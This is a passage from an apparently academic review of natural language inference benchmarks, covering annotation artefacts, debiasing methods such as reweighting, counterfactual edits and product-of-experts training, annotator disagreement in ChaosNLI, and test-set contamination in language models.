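The simplest change to the data is filtering, which means training a weak classifier, such as a hypothesis-only model, and deleting the items it labels correctly. This can reverse a cue instead of removing it, as with "no" in the Hard items. Of the 108 SNLI hypotheses containing "sleeping" that Poliak and colleagues counted, about 95 are contradictions. If a filter deletes those, a model can use the word to rule out contradiction. To balance the word across the three labels, a researcher would have to keep only six or seven of the contradictions, losing about four fifths of the items that contain it.

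Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2019), in *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets to Improve Cross-dataset Generalization*, kept every item but gave each a weight in training:

w = 1 / P(label | hypothesis)

P is the probability that a BERT model assigns to the item's label when given only the hypothesis. Suppose the 108 "sleeping" items are 95 contradictions, 7 neutral items and 6 entailments, and BERT's estimates match these shares. The weights are then 1.1, 15.4 and 18, and each label's weights add up to 108, so the word no longer predicts the label. But the 13 neutral and entailment items now have two thirds of the total weight, and a mislabelled one counts as much as about 15 contradictions. Zhang and colleagues therefore added a smoothing term, ε, to make the weights less extreme. With ε at 0.1, the weight of 18 falls to 6.7.

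They tested the weights on DIIN, a strong pre-BERT network, and split the test items into Easy and Hard, as Gururangan and colleagues had done.

| Training data | Weights | Same dataset, all items | Easy | Hard | SICK | JOCI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SNLI | Equal | 87.0% | 93.5% | 73.8% | 52.1% | 45.6% |
| SNLI | ε = 0.01 | 78.9% | 80.7% | 75.4% | 52.7% | 46.2% |
| SNLI | ε = 0.1 | 83.6% | 87.3% | 76.0% | 53.5% | 47.8% |
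| MultiNLI | Equal | 76.2% | 84.9% | 66.2% | 56.7% | 41.2% |
| MultiNLI | ε = 0.02 | 66.7% | 70.6% | 62.2% | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| MultiNLI | ε = 0.1 | 71.5% | 76.3% | 66.1% | 58.4% | 48.8% |

With the stronger SNLI weights, the gap between Easy and Hard items shrank from 20 points to 5, but mostly because DIIN got worse on the Easy ones. After training on MultiNLI, it didn't improve on Hard items. The gains on SICK are weak evidence, since all the scores there are close to or below the 57% from always answering "neutral". The improvement on JOCI after training on MultiNLI is more convincing. MultiNLI's hypothesis cues tend to point to the wrong label in JOCI, so a model that relies on them less should do better there.

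### Editing a pair until its label changes

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, added items instead of removing them. They sampled 2,500 SNLI pairs and paid crowdworkers to change each pair's label by editing one sentence at a time, without making unnecessary changes. Workers edited the hypothesis and the premise once each for both of the other labels, so each original pair produced four new ones. For example, "There is an elderly woman in a crowd" follows from a premise about an elderly woman pushing a wheelchair. A worker made the pair neutral by changing "woman" in the premise to "person". Other workers checked the labels, and Kaushik and colleagues discarded about 9% of the data.

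With the edited premises, each original hypothesis occurs with all three labels. A hypothesis-only model trained on all of SNLI scored 69.0% on the original pairs but 15.4% on those with edited premises. The second figure follows almost exactly from the first. Each hypothesis has two edited premises, one for each label that was wrong in the original pair. The model gives the same answer whichever premise is used, so if it was right about the original pair it is wrong about both edited ones, and if it was wrong it is right about one of the two. It was wrong on 31% of the original pairs, so it should score half of that, 15.5%, on the edited ones.

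The edited premises are therefore a severe test for any model that relies on hypothesis cues. BERT's results were as follows:

| BERT's training data | Original pairs | Edited premises | Edited hypotheses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,670 original pairs | 72.2% | 39.7% | 59.5% |
| 8,300 original pairs | 77.8% | 44.6% | 66.1% |
| 8,300 pairs, original and edited | 73.5% | 64.6% | 69.6% |
| 500,000 original pairs | 90.4% | 54.3% | 74.3% |

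With the same number of training pairs, the edits raised scores by 20 points on edited premises and lowered them by about four on original pairs. They helped much less on edited hypotheses, where BERT did better with 60 times as much ordinary data.

The edited test pairs came from the same workers and instructions as the edited training pairs, so BERT might have learned to recognise an edit and treat it differently. Kaushik and colleagues checked this by training BERT to tell edited pairs from original ones. BERT did no better than the majority baseline on edited premises and only three points better on edited hypotheses. But the workers' old habits returned, and "no" and "inside" were among the ten words they added most often when they edited a hypothesis to turn an entailment into a contradiction.

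Later results on other test data were less encouraging. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) reports the negative result stated in its title. *UNMASK* cites Joshi and He (2021), *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, as finding that the benefit depends on the kind of edit. That makes sense, because changing "woman" to "person" teaches a model about those words but not about tense, for example. Yang, Hwang and So (2024), in *Relation-based Counterfactual Data Augmentation and Contrastive Learning for Robustifying Natural Language Inference*, generated the edited pairs automatically and added a training objective that separates similar pairs with different labels. They report gains on both edited and ordinary NLI data.

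### Edits by a language model

Kaushik and colleagues paid 65 cents for each edit, which makes a large dataset expensive. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, Román Jaimes (2025) used GPT-5 mini to make the edits. The study first ranked two-word phrases in SNLI hypotheses by how strongly they are associated with a label. For example, "Nobody is" occurs 1,784 times with contradiction and never with another label. GPT-5 mini then edited the premises of items containing the top phrases so that the label changed, and the study kept only the edits that passed checks by two language models.

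This produced 14,631 new training pairs. Román Jaimes used them to fine-tune ELECTRA-Small, a small model similar to BERT, already trained on SNLI. One version was fine-tuned only on the new pairs and their originals, and the other also on an equal number of random SNLI pairs, redrawn on each pass through the data. The main measure is consistency, the share of cases in which the model correctly labels both the original pair and its edited version.

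| Training | Ordinary SNLI | Original and edited items | Consistency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SNLI only | 89.4% | 81.6% | 63.5% |
| Then original and edited pairs | 84.1% | 90.4% | 81.0% |
| Then the same, mixed with random SNLI pairs | 88.4% | 90.3% | 81.0% |

Mixing in ordinary data cut the loss on SNLI from 5.3 points to 1.0 without reducing consistency. The figures imply that, before the extra training, the model got exactly one version right in about 36% of cases and both wrong in fewer than 1%. A model that keeps the same answer because the hypothesis hasn't changed would produce this pattern. After the extra training, the trained model still got exactly one version right in about 19% of cases.

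Part of the gain may be specific to this test, which has only 468 original items and their edited versions, all made by the same procedure as the training pairs. GPT-5 mini never produced a neutral item, so neutral is the right label for only a sixth of the test. The two judging models also had to assume that the scene contains only what the premise mentions, a stricter rule than SNLI's annotators followed. A model could improve its score on this test by learning these conventions.

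A model could also learn a new shortcut. When the hypothesis contains "nobody is", the label is contradiction with an original premise and entailment with an edited one. If GPT-5 mini's edits have a recognisable style, a model can label both pairs correctly by detecting that style and changing its answer from contradiction to entailment. The check that Kaushik and colleagues ran on their human edits would show whether this is possible here.

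### Writing items that fool a model

For Adversarial NLI, crowdworkers wrote hypotheses for a given text and label, as they did for SNLI, but tried to make a current model answer wrongly. The development and test sets contain only items that fooled the model and whose labels other people confirmed. There were three rounds, which Williams, Thrush and Kiela (2022), in *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset*, describe:

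| Round | Model to fool | Its training data | Source of the texts | Items that need reasoning about numbers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | BERT-Large | SNLI and MultiNLI | Wikipedia | 40.8% |
| 2 | Several RoBERTa-Large models | The same, plus FEVER (a fact-checking dataset) and round 1 | Wikipedia | 38.5% |
| 3 | Several RoBERTa-Large models | The same, plus round 2 | Several sources | 20.3% |

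The last column comes from a linguist who spent several hundred hours labelling all 3,200 development items by the kinds of inference they require. The writers had found that the first model often made mistakes with numbers. Williams, Thrush and Kiela suggest that the share of items involving numbers fell partly because later models learned from those items and stopped making the same mistakes. But the share barely changed in round 2 and halved only when texts from outside Wikipedia were added, so the change of source may explain most of the drop.

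The adversarial procedure does not remove the main cause of annotation artefacts, because the writer still knows the label before choosing the words. In round 1, only 17% of the items that depend on numbers are neutral, about half the share that an even split across the labels would give. A model could therefore gain some accuracy by avoiding "neutral" whenever an item contains a number.

Trying to fool a model also encourages annotators to write trick questions. One text describes *Toolbox Murders*, a 2004 remake of a 1978 film, and the hypothesis is that *Toolbox Murders* is both 41 and 15 years old. The gold label is entailment, but the hypothesis was true only in 2019, when someone wrote it.

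Training on such items improves performance on similar ones, but it can lower accuracy on SNLI, as in the experiment with sentence graphs described at the start.

### Training alongside a frozen shortcut model

Other methods leave the items alone and change what the model gains from learning a cue. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, first train a deliberately limited model that can use only the shortcut, for example by seeing nothing but the word overlap between the sentences. They freeze it and train the main model in combination with it, using a formula called a product of experts:

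p̂ = softmax(log p + log b)

Here p is the main model's list of probabilities for the labels, b is the shortcut model's list, and p̂ is the combined prediction. The formula multiplies the two probabilities for each label and rescales the results to add up to 1. Training adjusts only the main model, to make p̂ correct. At test time, Clark and colleagues discard the shortcut model and use p alone.

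Suppose the right label is entailment and the main model has learned nothing yet, so it gives each label a probability of one third. The combined prediction then equals the shortcut model's. The loss is −log of the combined probability of the right label, and the gradient that raises the main model's score for that label has size 1 minus that probability.

| Shortcut model's probabilities (entailment, neutral, contradiction) | Combined probability of entailment | Loss | Force on the main model |
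| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No shortcut model (ordinary training) | 0.33 | 1.10 | 0.67 |
| 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| 0.05, 0.90, 0.05 | 0.05 | 3.00 | 0.95 |

In the second row, the shortcut model already predicts the correct label, so the main model learns about a seventh as much from the item as it would in ordinary training. In the third row, the shortcut model gives a wrong label high probability, and the main model learns more than usual.

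This can change the balance of a whole dataset. McCoy and colleagues found 2,158 MultiNLI pairs that support the overlap shortcut and 261 that contradict it. In ordinary training, the supporting pairs start with about eight times as much total influence. If a shortcut model gives entailment a probability of 0.90 for all these pairs and splits the rest equally between the other two labels, the totals become about 216 for the supporting pairs and 248 for the contradicting ones, so the main model gains little by learning the shortcut again.

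Clark and colleagues acknowledge that the method in effect reduces the amount of training data, because training puts little pressure on the main model to learn why an easy item's label is correct. They would prefer a method that made the model solve those items in some other way, but they did not have one.

### A cue whose effect is known

Clark and colleagues also added an artificial cue, because it is hard to tell how well a model would do without a natural one. They put 0, 1 or 2 at the start of every MultiNLI hypothesis and made the number match the label 80% of the time. They then trained a network similar to ESIM.

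| Training | Test with random numbers | Test where the numbers still match 80% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 69.4% | 86.5% |
| Product of experts | 76.3% | 81.3% |
| Ordinary, but with random numbers in training | 78.9% | 78.9% |

The last row shows what the network could do if the cue had never been useful. Product-of-experts training recovered about seven of the nine and a half points lost to the cue, but it lowered accuracy by five points on the test where the cue still worked. A model can therefore get better at inference and still score lower on an ordinary test set, because using the cue raises scores there too.

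The formula assumes that the cue and the rest of the item are independent, given the label. To test what happens when this assumption fails, Clark and colleagues added a second number at the end of the hypothesis that showed whether the first was reliable. When the first number was unreliable, the main model should have ignored it and given the indicated label a probability of about 33%, but it gave 22.5%. It had learned in training to cancel out the shortcut model's mistakes, and it kept doing so after the shortcut model was removed. A variant that lets the main model set how much weight the shortcut model gets on each item raised the figure to 34.5%.

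The gains were smaller for the real overlap shortcut. BERT's score on HANS rose from 62.4% to 67.9%, while its MultiNLI score fell from 84.2% to 83.0%. A simpler method, which weights each item by 1 minus the shortcut model's probability for the right label, did slightly better, scoring 69.2% on HANS and 83.5% on MultiNLI. Clark and colleagues saw large differences between runs, as expected from the hundred copies of BERT described earlier. Ordinary BERT scored only 52.4% on HANS in *UNMASK*, and this 10-point difference between the two research groups' baselines is larger than either gain.

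### A recent study of hypothesis cues

*Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (Mathew, April 2026) reported that product-of-experts training lowered ELECTRA-small's accuracy on SNLI only from 89.30% to 89.10%, a loss of about 20 test items. The model's answers agreed with those of a hypothesis-only model 45.00% of the time, down from 49.85%.

The study weights each item by 1/confidence^1.5, where confidence is the hypothesis-only model's highest probability for any label, instead of using the product formula its title suggests. This reduces the weight of items on which that model is confident, whether it is right or wrong. The confidently wrong items would teach the main model not to trust the cue, and the product formula gives them more influence.

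The drop in agreement is also hard to interpret, because even a perfect model would agree with the hypothesis-only model whenever that model is right. Mathew gives the hypothesis-only model's accuracy as 57.7% in some places and 45.8% in others. The first figure can't be correct for the model in this comparison, because if one model is right on 57.7% of the items and another on 89.1%, they must both be right on at least 46.8% of them, which is more than the published agreement. With the second figure, a perfect model would agree 45.8% of the time, so the new training brought agreement close to that of a perfect model.

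Some direct evidence suggests that inference improved. Accuracy on 150 SNLI items with a negation and high word overlap rose from 78.9% to 82.7%, but that is a difference of only about six items.

### Finding the shortcuts automatically

Clark and colleagues' methods require researchers to know the shortcut in advance. *UNMASK* tries to avoid this by having GPT-4o propose surface patterns in unlabelled MultiNLI items, each written as a short program that detects it. Statistical tests reduced 625 proposals to ten. GPT-4o then rewrote items to remove each pattern without changing the label, to see whether the classifier's confidence in the label associated with that pattern fell.

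BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa on six. Removing an overlap of more than two words, for example, lowered the probability of "entailment" by about 15 points. The test did not show that either model relied on the pattern most strongly tied to its label, which pairs a word like "every" in the premise with one like "never" in the hypothesis. This is weak evidence that the models do not use it, since the test had only 27 usable items.

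The discovery was less independent than it seems. Papers about negation and overlap in MultiNLI were probably in GPT-4o's training text, and the prompt gave word overlap and length ratios as examples of what a program could check. The approach also can't find shortcuts that are hard to write as a short program, such as a writer's style.

The patterns then served as input to the shortcut model in product-of-experts training. The table gives averages over three runs on the non-entailed items in HANS. It also includes an older method, Just Train Twice, which doesn't require researchers to specify a shortcut. It trains a model once and then again with more weight on the items the model got wrong.

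| Model | Training on MultiNLI | SNLI | Overlap items | Subsequence items | Constituent items |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT | Ordinary | 80.1% | 9.5% | 1.4% | 5.3% |
| BERT | Product of experts | 80.2% | 54.3% | 15.3% | 29.0% |
| BERT | Just Train Twice | 75.4% | 34.2% | 25.5% | 34.0% |
| RoBERTa | Ordinary | 84.3% | 80.5% | 30.2% | 40.7% |
| RoBERTa | Product of experts | 84.7% | 88.4% | 36.4% | 52.0% |
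| RoBERTa | Just Train Twice | 81.9% | 74.3% | 37.3% | 40.2% |

BERT improved from 9.5% to an average of 54.3% on overlap items and lost only 0.9 points on MultiNLI. But the size of the gain is very uncertain, because the three runs scored 37.4%, 50.9% and 74.7%, a standard deviation of 18.9 points. Switching to RoBERTa helped more than changing BERT's training. Just Train Twice lowered BERT's SNLI score by almost five points and made RoBERTa worse on overlap items.

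### Whether the model infers better or only avoids the cue

BERT gained far more on non-entailed items than it lost on entailed ones. If it had just answered "entailment" less often, the gain and loss would have been about equal. The published averages imply that its accuracy on entailed HANS items fell only from about 99% to 95%. Even if all of that loss was on entailed overlap items, accuracy there would have fallen by about 14 points, against a gain of 45 on non-entailed overlap items. BERT must have used other information to distinguish the two, probably grammatical knowledge that ordinary training on MultiNLI had left unused. It also improved on real sentences, and its accuracy on 87 neutral MultiNLI items containing a negation rose from 62.1% to 71.3%.

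But BERT had not learned a general rule. It still got about 85% of the non-entailed subsequence items wrong, even though their hypotheses also consist entirely of words from the premise. Its need for more help with one kind of overlap than with another suggests that it did not understand the sentences.

Better results on HANS do not show that the shortcut model's cue was responsible. In one comparison in *UNMASK*, the shortcut model used only the ten single words most strongly associated with labels, so it could not detect overlap between two sentences. BERT's accuracy on the overlap items was still 40.1%. That figure is from one run, and BERT's runs vary so much that chance could explain much of it. Product-of-experts training may also weaken several shortcuts at once, because a model that learns less from easy items learns less from all the cues they contain.

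Neither explanation suggests broad progress in inference. On the three rounds of Adversarial NLI, BERT scored 22.9%, 28.4% and 29.9% after product-of-experts training, and RoBERTa scored 31.8%, 27.4% and 29.8%. Scores below one third are unsurprising on items chosen because they fooled similar models. The items also require reasoning about numbers, references and facts, which models do not learn from giving less weight to easy MultiNLI items.

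## What a score means when annotators disagree and models may have seen the test

Five annotators are plenty for choosing a gold label when nearly everyone would give the same answer. But if 55% of people would choose entailment for an item and 45% neutral, a majority of five would choose neutral about 41% of the time, so the gold label depends heavily on which five people annotated it. A model can also lose a point for an answer that almost half of all readers would give.

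### Splits that remain with more annotators

In *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019) tested whether more annotators would settle such cases. They took 100 pairs from each of five datasets, including SNLI and MultiNLI, and had 50 people rate each pair on a slider from "definitely not true" to "definitely true". After they removed unreliable raters and unusable answers, 496 pairs remained, with an average of 39 ratings each.

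If disagreement is only noise around one correct answer, the ratings for a pair should form a single bell curve, wide for hard pairs and narrow for easy ones. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski fitted both a single curve and a mixture of curves to most of each pair's ratings, then checked which better predicted the ten ratings they had held back. One curve was enough for most pairs. For 20% of pairs, the mixture had a second curve that covered more than a fifth of the ratings. People were split, for example, over whether swatting something is necessarily forceful. Some pairs had two clear clusters of ratings, but in others the second curve may only reflect ratings piled up at one end of the slider, which a single bell curve also fits badly.

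Giving raters more context did not reduce their disagreement. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski used 300 pairs of related words and showed raters the words alone, a sentence containing them, or a whole paragraph. The variance of the ratings was 0.34 for words, 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 for paragraphs. Some of this increase may be due to carelessness, since long texts are tiring. Their measure of separate clusters in the ratings, which random mistakes should affect less, rose between words and sentences but hardly at all between sentences and paragraphs.

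*What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?* (Nie, Zhou and Bansal, 2020) introduced ChaosNLI, in which each item has 100 annotations using the three usual labels. The researchers chose 1,514 SNLI and 1,599 MultiNLI development items on which only three of the original five labels matched. Workers had to pass a test before annotating, and the researchers kept checking them with items whose answer was clear.

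| Premise (shortened) | Hypothesis (shortened) | Original labels | New labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A person is gliding with a huge parachute | The person is falling to safety with the parachute | 3 entailment, 2 neutral | 50 entailment, 50 neutral |
| A woman on a bench is wearing headphones | A woman is listening to music | 3 entailment, 2 neutral | 7 entailment, 93 neutral |
| He saw Adrin's hands cocking a pair of pistols | He had spotted Adrin preparing to fire | 2 entailment, 3 neutral | 94 entailment, 5 neutral, 1 contradiction |

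Both labels for the parachute item are defensible. A parachute normally brings people down safely, but this person may be gliding for fun, with no danger to escape. The other two items have a clear answer that the first five annotators missed.

The majority label changed on 25% of the SNLI items and 32% of the MultiNLI items. These changed items make up 3.8% and 5.1% of the full development sets, so a model that gave the answer most people prefer would score at most about 96% on SNLI and 95% on MultiNLI.

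Nie and colleagues measured disagreement by entropy, where pᵢ is the share of annotators who chose label i:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Entropy is 0 if everyone agrees, 1 for the parachute item and 1.58 if the three labels are equally common. The accuracy of BERT, RoBERTa and similar models fell from about 90% on the items with the least disagreement to about 50% on those with the most. Some of that drop is unavoidable, because the majority label on close items can change with a different group of annotators. When a second group of 100 people labelled 200 items from each dataset, their majority matched the first group's on 94% of the SNLI items and 86% of the MultiNLI items.

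### One label, a distribution or two labels

Both research groups proposed testing whether a model can predict how people's answers divide. A classifier already gives each label a probability, so researchers can compare these with the shares of annotators. Nie and colleagues used the Jensen–Shannon distance between the human shares p and the model's probabilities q:

distance = √( ½ Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ / mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ log(qᵢ / mᵢ) ), where mᵢ = (pᵢ + qᵢ) / 2

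With natural logarithms, a model that assigns all its probability to entailment is 0.46 away from the 50–50 split on the parachute item. A model that gives the three labels equal probability is 0.36 away, and a perfect match is 0. The table shows averages for ChaosNLI. The accuracy in the first row comes from always choosing the most frequent label.

| Source of answers | SNLI items, accuracy on new majority | SNLI items, distance | MultiNLI items, accuracy on new majority | MultiNLI items, distance |
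| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal probabilities | 53.7% | 0.383 | 46.3% | 0.302 |
| BERT base | 72.9% | 0.235 | 55.9% | 0.306 |
| RoBERTa large | 78.7% | 0.221 | 63.5% | 0.311 |
| Second group of 100 people | 94% | 0.061 | 86% | 0.070 |

On the MultiNLI items, every tested model's label probabilities were slightly further from the distribution of human labels than equal probabilities were, and more accurate models were no closer. The models had been trained on single labels, so they were never trained to reproduce disagreement among annotators.

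A distribution of labels shows how annotators split but not why. Kalouli, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Curing the SICK and Other NLI Maladies*, argue that many splits arise because some annotators apply strict logic and others common sense. For example, if a group of people is on a beach, most annotators would probably infer that the group is near the sea, but the strictly logical label is neutral because lakes have beaches too. Kalouli and colleagues therefore want annotators to give a label for each standard.

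They tried this on 100 of ChaosNLI's MultiNLI items. Ten crowdworkers labelled each item twice, once as a judge in court and once as a person on the street. For 38 items, the majority chose neutral as a judge and entailment as a person on the street. For 45, the majority chose the same label in both roles. In one item, the premise is that most of *Slate* magazine will not appear next week, the last of its summer weeks off, and the hypothesis is "Slate won't be published much this summer."

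| Method | Result for the *Slate* item |
| --- | --- |
| One majority label | Entailment |
| Distribution of 100 labels | 62 entailment, 31 neutral, 7 contradiction |
| Two standards | Neutral as a judge, entailment as a person on the street |

The two labels plausibly explain the split between 62 and 31, but asking for two labels encourages people to find a difference. The published results give only majorities, so they don't show whether workers disagreed less once they knew which standard to apply. Kalouli and colleagues expected almost complete agreement on the strict label, but when three of them labelled 3,138 difficult SICK pairs, their Fleiss' kappa for that label was only 0.635. The two standards led to different labels on 307 of those pairs, about 10%.

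Models can learn the distinction between logical and common-sense labels to some extent. On the 149 test pairs where the two labels differ, RoBERTa matched the logical label 49.8% of the time after training on logical labels, but 35.5% after training on common-sense ones. It matched the common-sense label 38.1% of the time after training on logical labels and 49.5% after training on common-sense ones.

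The choice among the three methods depends on what the test is for. Two labels suit a test of logic best, because a model should not lose points for being strict. A distribution is more useful for predicting how readers will understand a text. One label is enough for the many items on which nearly everyone agrees.

### Whether negation and quantifiers divide annotators

If some readers notice that "not" reverses an inference and others don't, they will choose different labels. Haram Choi tested this idea in two studies from July 2026. For *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?*, a program sorted ChaosNLI's hypotheses into 2,558 that had only upward contexts and 555 that contained a word such as "not", "few" or "most". The second group attracted more disagreement. Choi measured the difference with Cliff's delta:

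δ = P(upward item has more disagreement) − P(upward item has less disagreement)

The result was −0.284. If one item is drawn from each group, the upward one will have less disagreement about 64% of the time.

Mixing the two datasets accounts for part of this. Such words are far more common in MultiNLI's hypotheses than in SNLI's, and ChaosNLI's MultiNLI items are also more disputed, with an average entropy of 1.07 against 0.80. Within MultiNLI alone, the difference between upward and downward hypotheses was only −0.110. The program also made mistakes, such as treating "little" in "little children" as a downward word. Choi calculated that errors at the measured rate could make the effect negligible if they fell mostly on the items that most influenced the result. Even ignoring these problems, the sorting explained less than 4% of the variation in disagreement between items.

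The second study, *Selection Shapes the Boundary*, applied the same program to the whole SNLI and MultiNLI development sets, using the original five labels. This time, hypotheses with non-upward words had slightly more agreement, with a delta of 0.032 on SNLI and 0.045 and 0.059 on the two parts of MultiNLI. In MultiNLI's matched set, they made up 31% of the items with a three-to-two majority or a similar split, and 35% of the unanimous ones. All three deltas are below 0.10, the smallest difference that Choi had decided in advance would matter. The earlier pattern disappeared, but the data are too weak to conclude that it reversed.

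ChaosNLI's selection rule could have produced the earlier pattern. An item can have only three matching labels because people are divided or because a fairly clear item happened to get two unusual answers. The hypothetical example below has 1,000 items of each type and assumes that annotators choose between only two labels.

| | Upward hypotheses | Other hypotheses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How people would divide | 80–20 on every item | Unanimous on 500 items, 60–40 on 500 |
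| Items with five matching labels | About 328 | About 544 |
| Items with three matching labels | About 256 | About 288 |
| True division on the items with three matching labels | 80–20 | 60–40 |

In the full set, annotators are more often unanimous about the other hypotheses. But anyone who collects 100 labels for just the items in the third row will find much more disagreement, because the rule has removed all the items annotators were unanimous about.

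Choi calls selection the leading interpretation, but neither study shows that the real items divide in this way. The mixture of datasets may also have contributed. The original five annotators agreed about equally often on SNLI and MultiNLI, so combining the full sets doesn't create this kind of difference, but combining the selected items does. The slightly higher agreement in the full sets may come from contradictions. Annotators agree most on these, and writers often made them by adding a negation.

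### Which benchmarks still separate models

Madaan and colleagues studied SNLI, MultiNLI, HANS, the third round of Adversarial NLI, and αNLI, in which a model chooses the better of two explanations for a pair of events. In both the Llama and Mistral families, larger models clearly did better than small ones on almost every benchmark. The exception was αNLI, where Llama 3.1 seemed to have reached its limit, as the 70B and 405B models both scored about 85%. Adversarial NLI left the most room for improvement, as no model exceeded 70%.

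Madaan and colleagues also read 40 of Llama 3.1 405B's wrong answers on MultiNLI, and every one involved some ambiguity. In one item, the premise is that the Cubans "wouldn't like that a bit" if someone annexed Cuba, and the hypothesis is that annexing Cuba is a great idea. The model answered neutral, as did 31 of ChaosNLI's 100 annotators, while the other 69 chose contradiction.

On ChaosNLI's MultiNLI items, the same model matched 64.0% of the original labels and 69.7% of the new majorities. RoBERTa, which had trained on SNLI and MultiNLI, matched more of the original labels (67.4%) than of the new majorities (63.5%). One of the five original labels comes from the person who wrote the hypothesis, so RoBERTa may have learned to recognise what writers intended. On the SNLI items, however, it matched the new majorities more often than the original labels.

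The Llama and Mistral models' probabilities were closer to the human distributions than those of models from BERT's generation, and larger models were closer than smaller ones. But every model's probabilities were much further from the human distributions than two groups of people's are from each other. These results may not apply to newer models.

In *Label and Explanation Variation in LLM-Based Annotation*, Kulmizev, Lombart and colleagues (2026) collected whole answers from language models instead of probabilities. They gave the models the instructions that human annotators had received and treated each response as coming from a separate participant. They varied the responses by changing the generation settings, using different sizes of one model, and pooling different models. Groups of models could produce label distributions similar to people's, but they also made unusual judgements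 and disagreed in ways of their own, so disagreement among models isn't enough to establish that an item is ambiguous to people. The models' explanations were longer than people's and much less varied in style. Kulmizev and colleagues advise against treating models as direct replacements for human annotators.

### Test items in training text

SNLI and MultiNLI have been on the web for years, so language models may have seen the test items in training. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) distinguishes input contamination, where the training text contains the test sentences without their answers, from input-and-label contamination, where it contains both and a model could memorise the answers.

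Researchers who have the training text can search it for test examples. *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) cites exact-match rates in one large web corpus from under 2% to over 50% for the tasks in GLUE, a collection that includes MultiNLI. Both extremes come from a different GLUE task built from Wikipedia, so they are little evidence about MultiNLI.

*Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (November 2026) provides more direct evidence by searching the open training corpus of the OLMo models. The corpus contained the premises of 21% of the MultiNLI items, compared with 72% and 71% for the first two rounds of Adversarial NLI. Premises come from existing texts, so finding one doesn't mean that the corpus contains the benchmark. Hypotheses are written for the benchmark, so finding a long one, which is unlikely to occur by coincidence, is a much better sign. The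 search found long hypotheses for only 1% to 4% of the items in either benchmark.

The study tried to explain why models lose less accuracy on MultiNLI than on Adversarial NLI when the text of the items is corrupted. Memorisation seems a poor explanation, because the corpus contained more of the source text for Adversarial NLI than for MultiNLI. In a second test, Qwen3.8-27B had to fill in one hidden content word in each item, and it recovered the word about as often for Adversarial NLI as for MultiNLI.

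Finding test text in a corpus also doesn't show that it raised a score. Madaan and colleagues trained two Llama-style models of their own and flagged items that shared sequences of eight tokens (words or parts of words) with the training text. They then estimated the effect on the score:

estimated gain = accuracy on all items − accuracy on unflagged items

The estimated gain was close to zero on SNLI and MultiNLI, although low thresholds flagged large parts of both. Only the 70B model's results are informative here, because the smaller model never scored above chance on either benchmark and so had no gain to detect. On Adversarial NLI, the lowest threshold flagged almost every item, leaving too few unflagged items for a reliable comparison.

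When a model's training data is secret, researchers have to look for signs of contamination in its behaviour. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (2023) tests whether a model assigns a higher probability to a test file's items in their published order than in a random order. A clear difference suggests that the model was trained on the file, since otherwise the published order should be no more probable than a random one. The test found no widespread word-for-word contamination in five open models on eight benchmarks. It requires access to the model's probabilities, and it could miss contamination if the model was trained on the items in a different order or in paraphrase.

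### The newest scores

Developers do not seem to have published SNLI or MultiNLI results for the strongest models of late 2026. The highest recent score for a prompted model is GPT-4o's 91% on MultiNLI, published in 2025.

That score shows that a model can do the task as MultiNLI defines it without examples in the prompt. The model may still have trained on labelled NLI data, because a developer can add MultiNLI's training items at a later stage, and a search of the web text would not find them. The score also doesn't show which items the model solved by inference and which by a shortcut.

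Scores higher than GPT-4o's would be hard to interpret. Individual annotators' labels match MultiNLI's gold labels 88.7% of the time, so GPT-4o already agrees with the gold labels about as often as a person does. GPT-4o lost nine points, and a model that always gave the answer most people prefer would lose about five of them too. A newer model that scored 97% would probably have learned, or memorised, some labels that most people reject.
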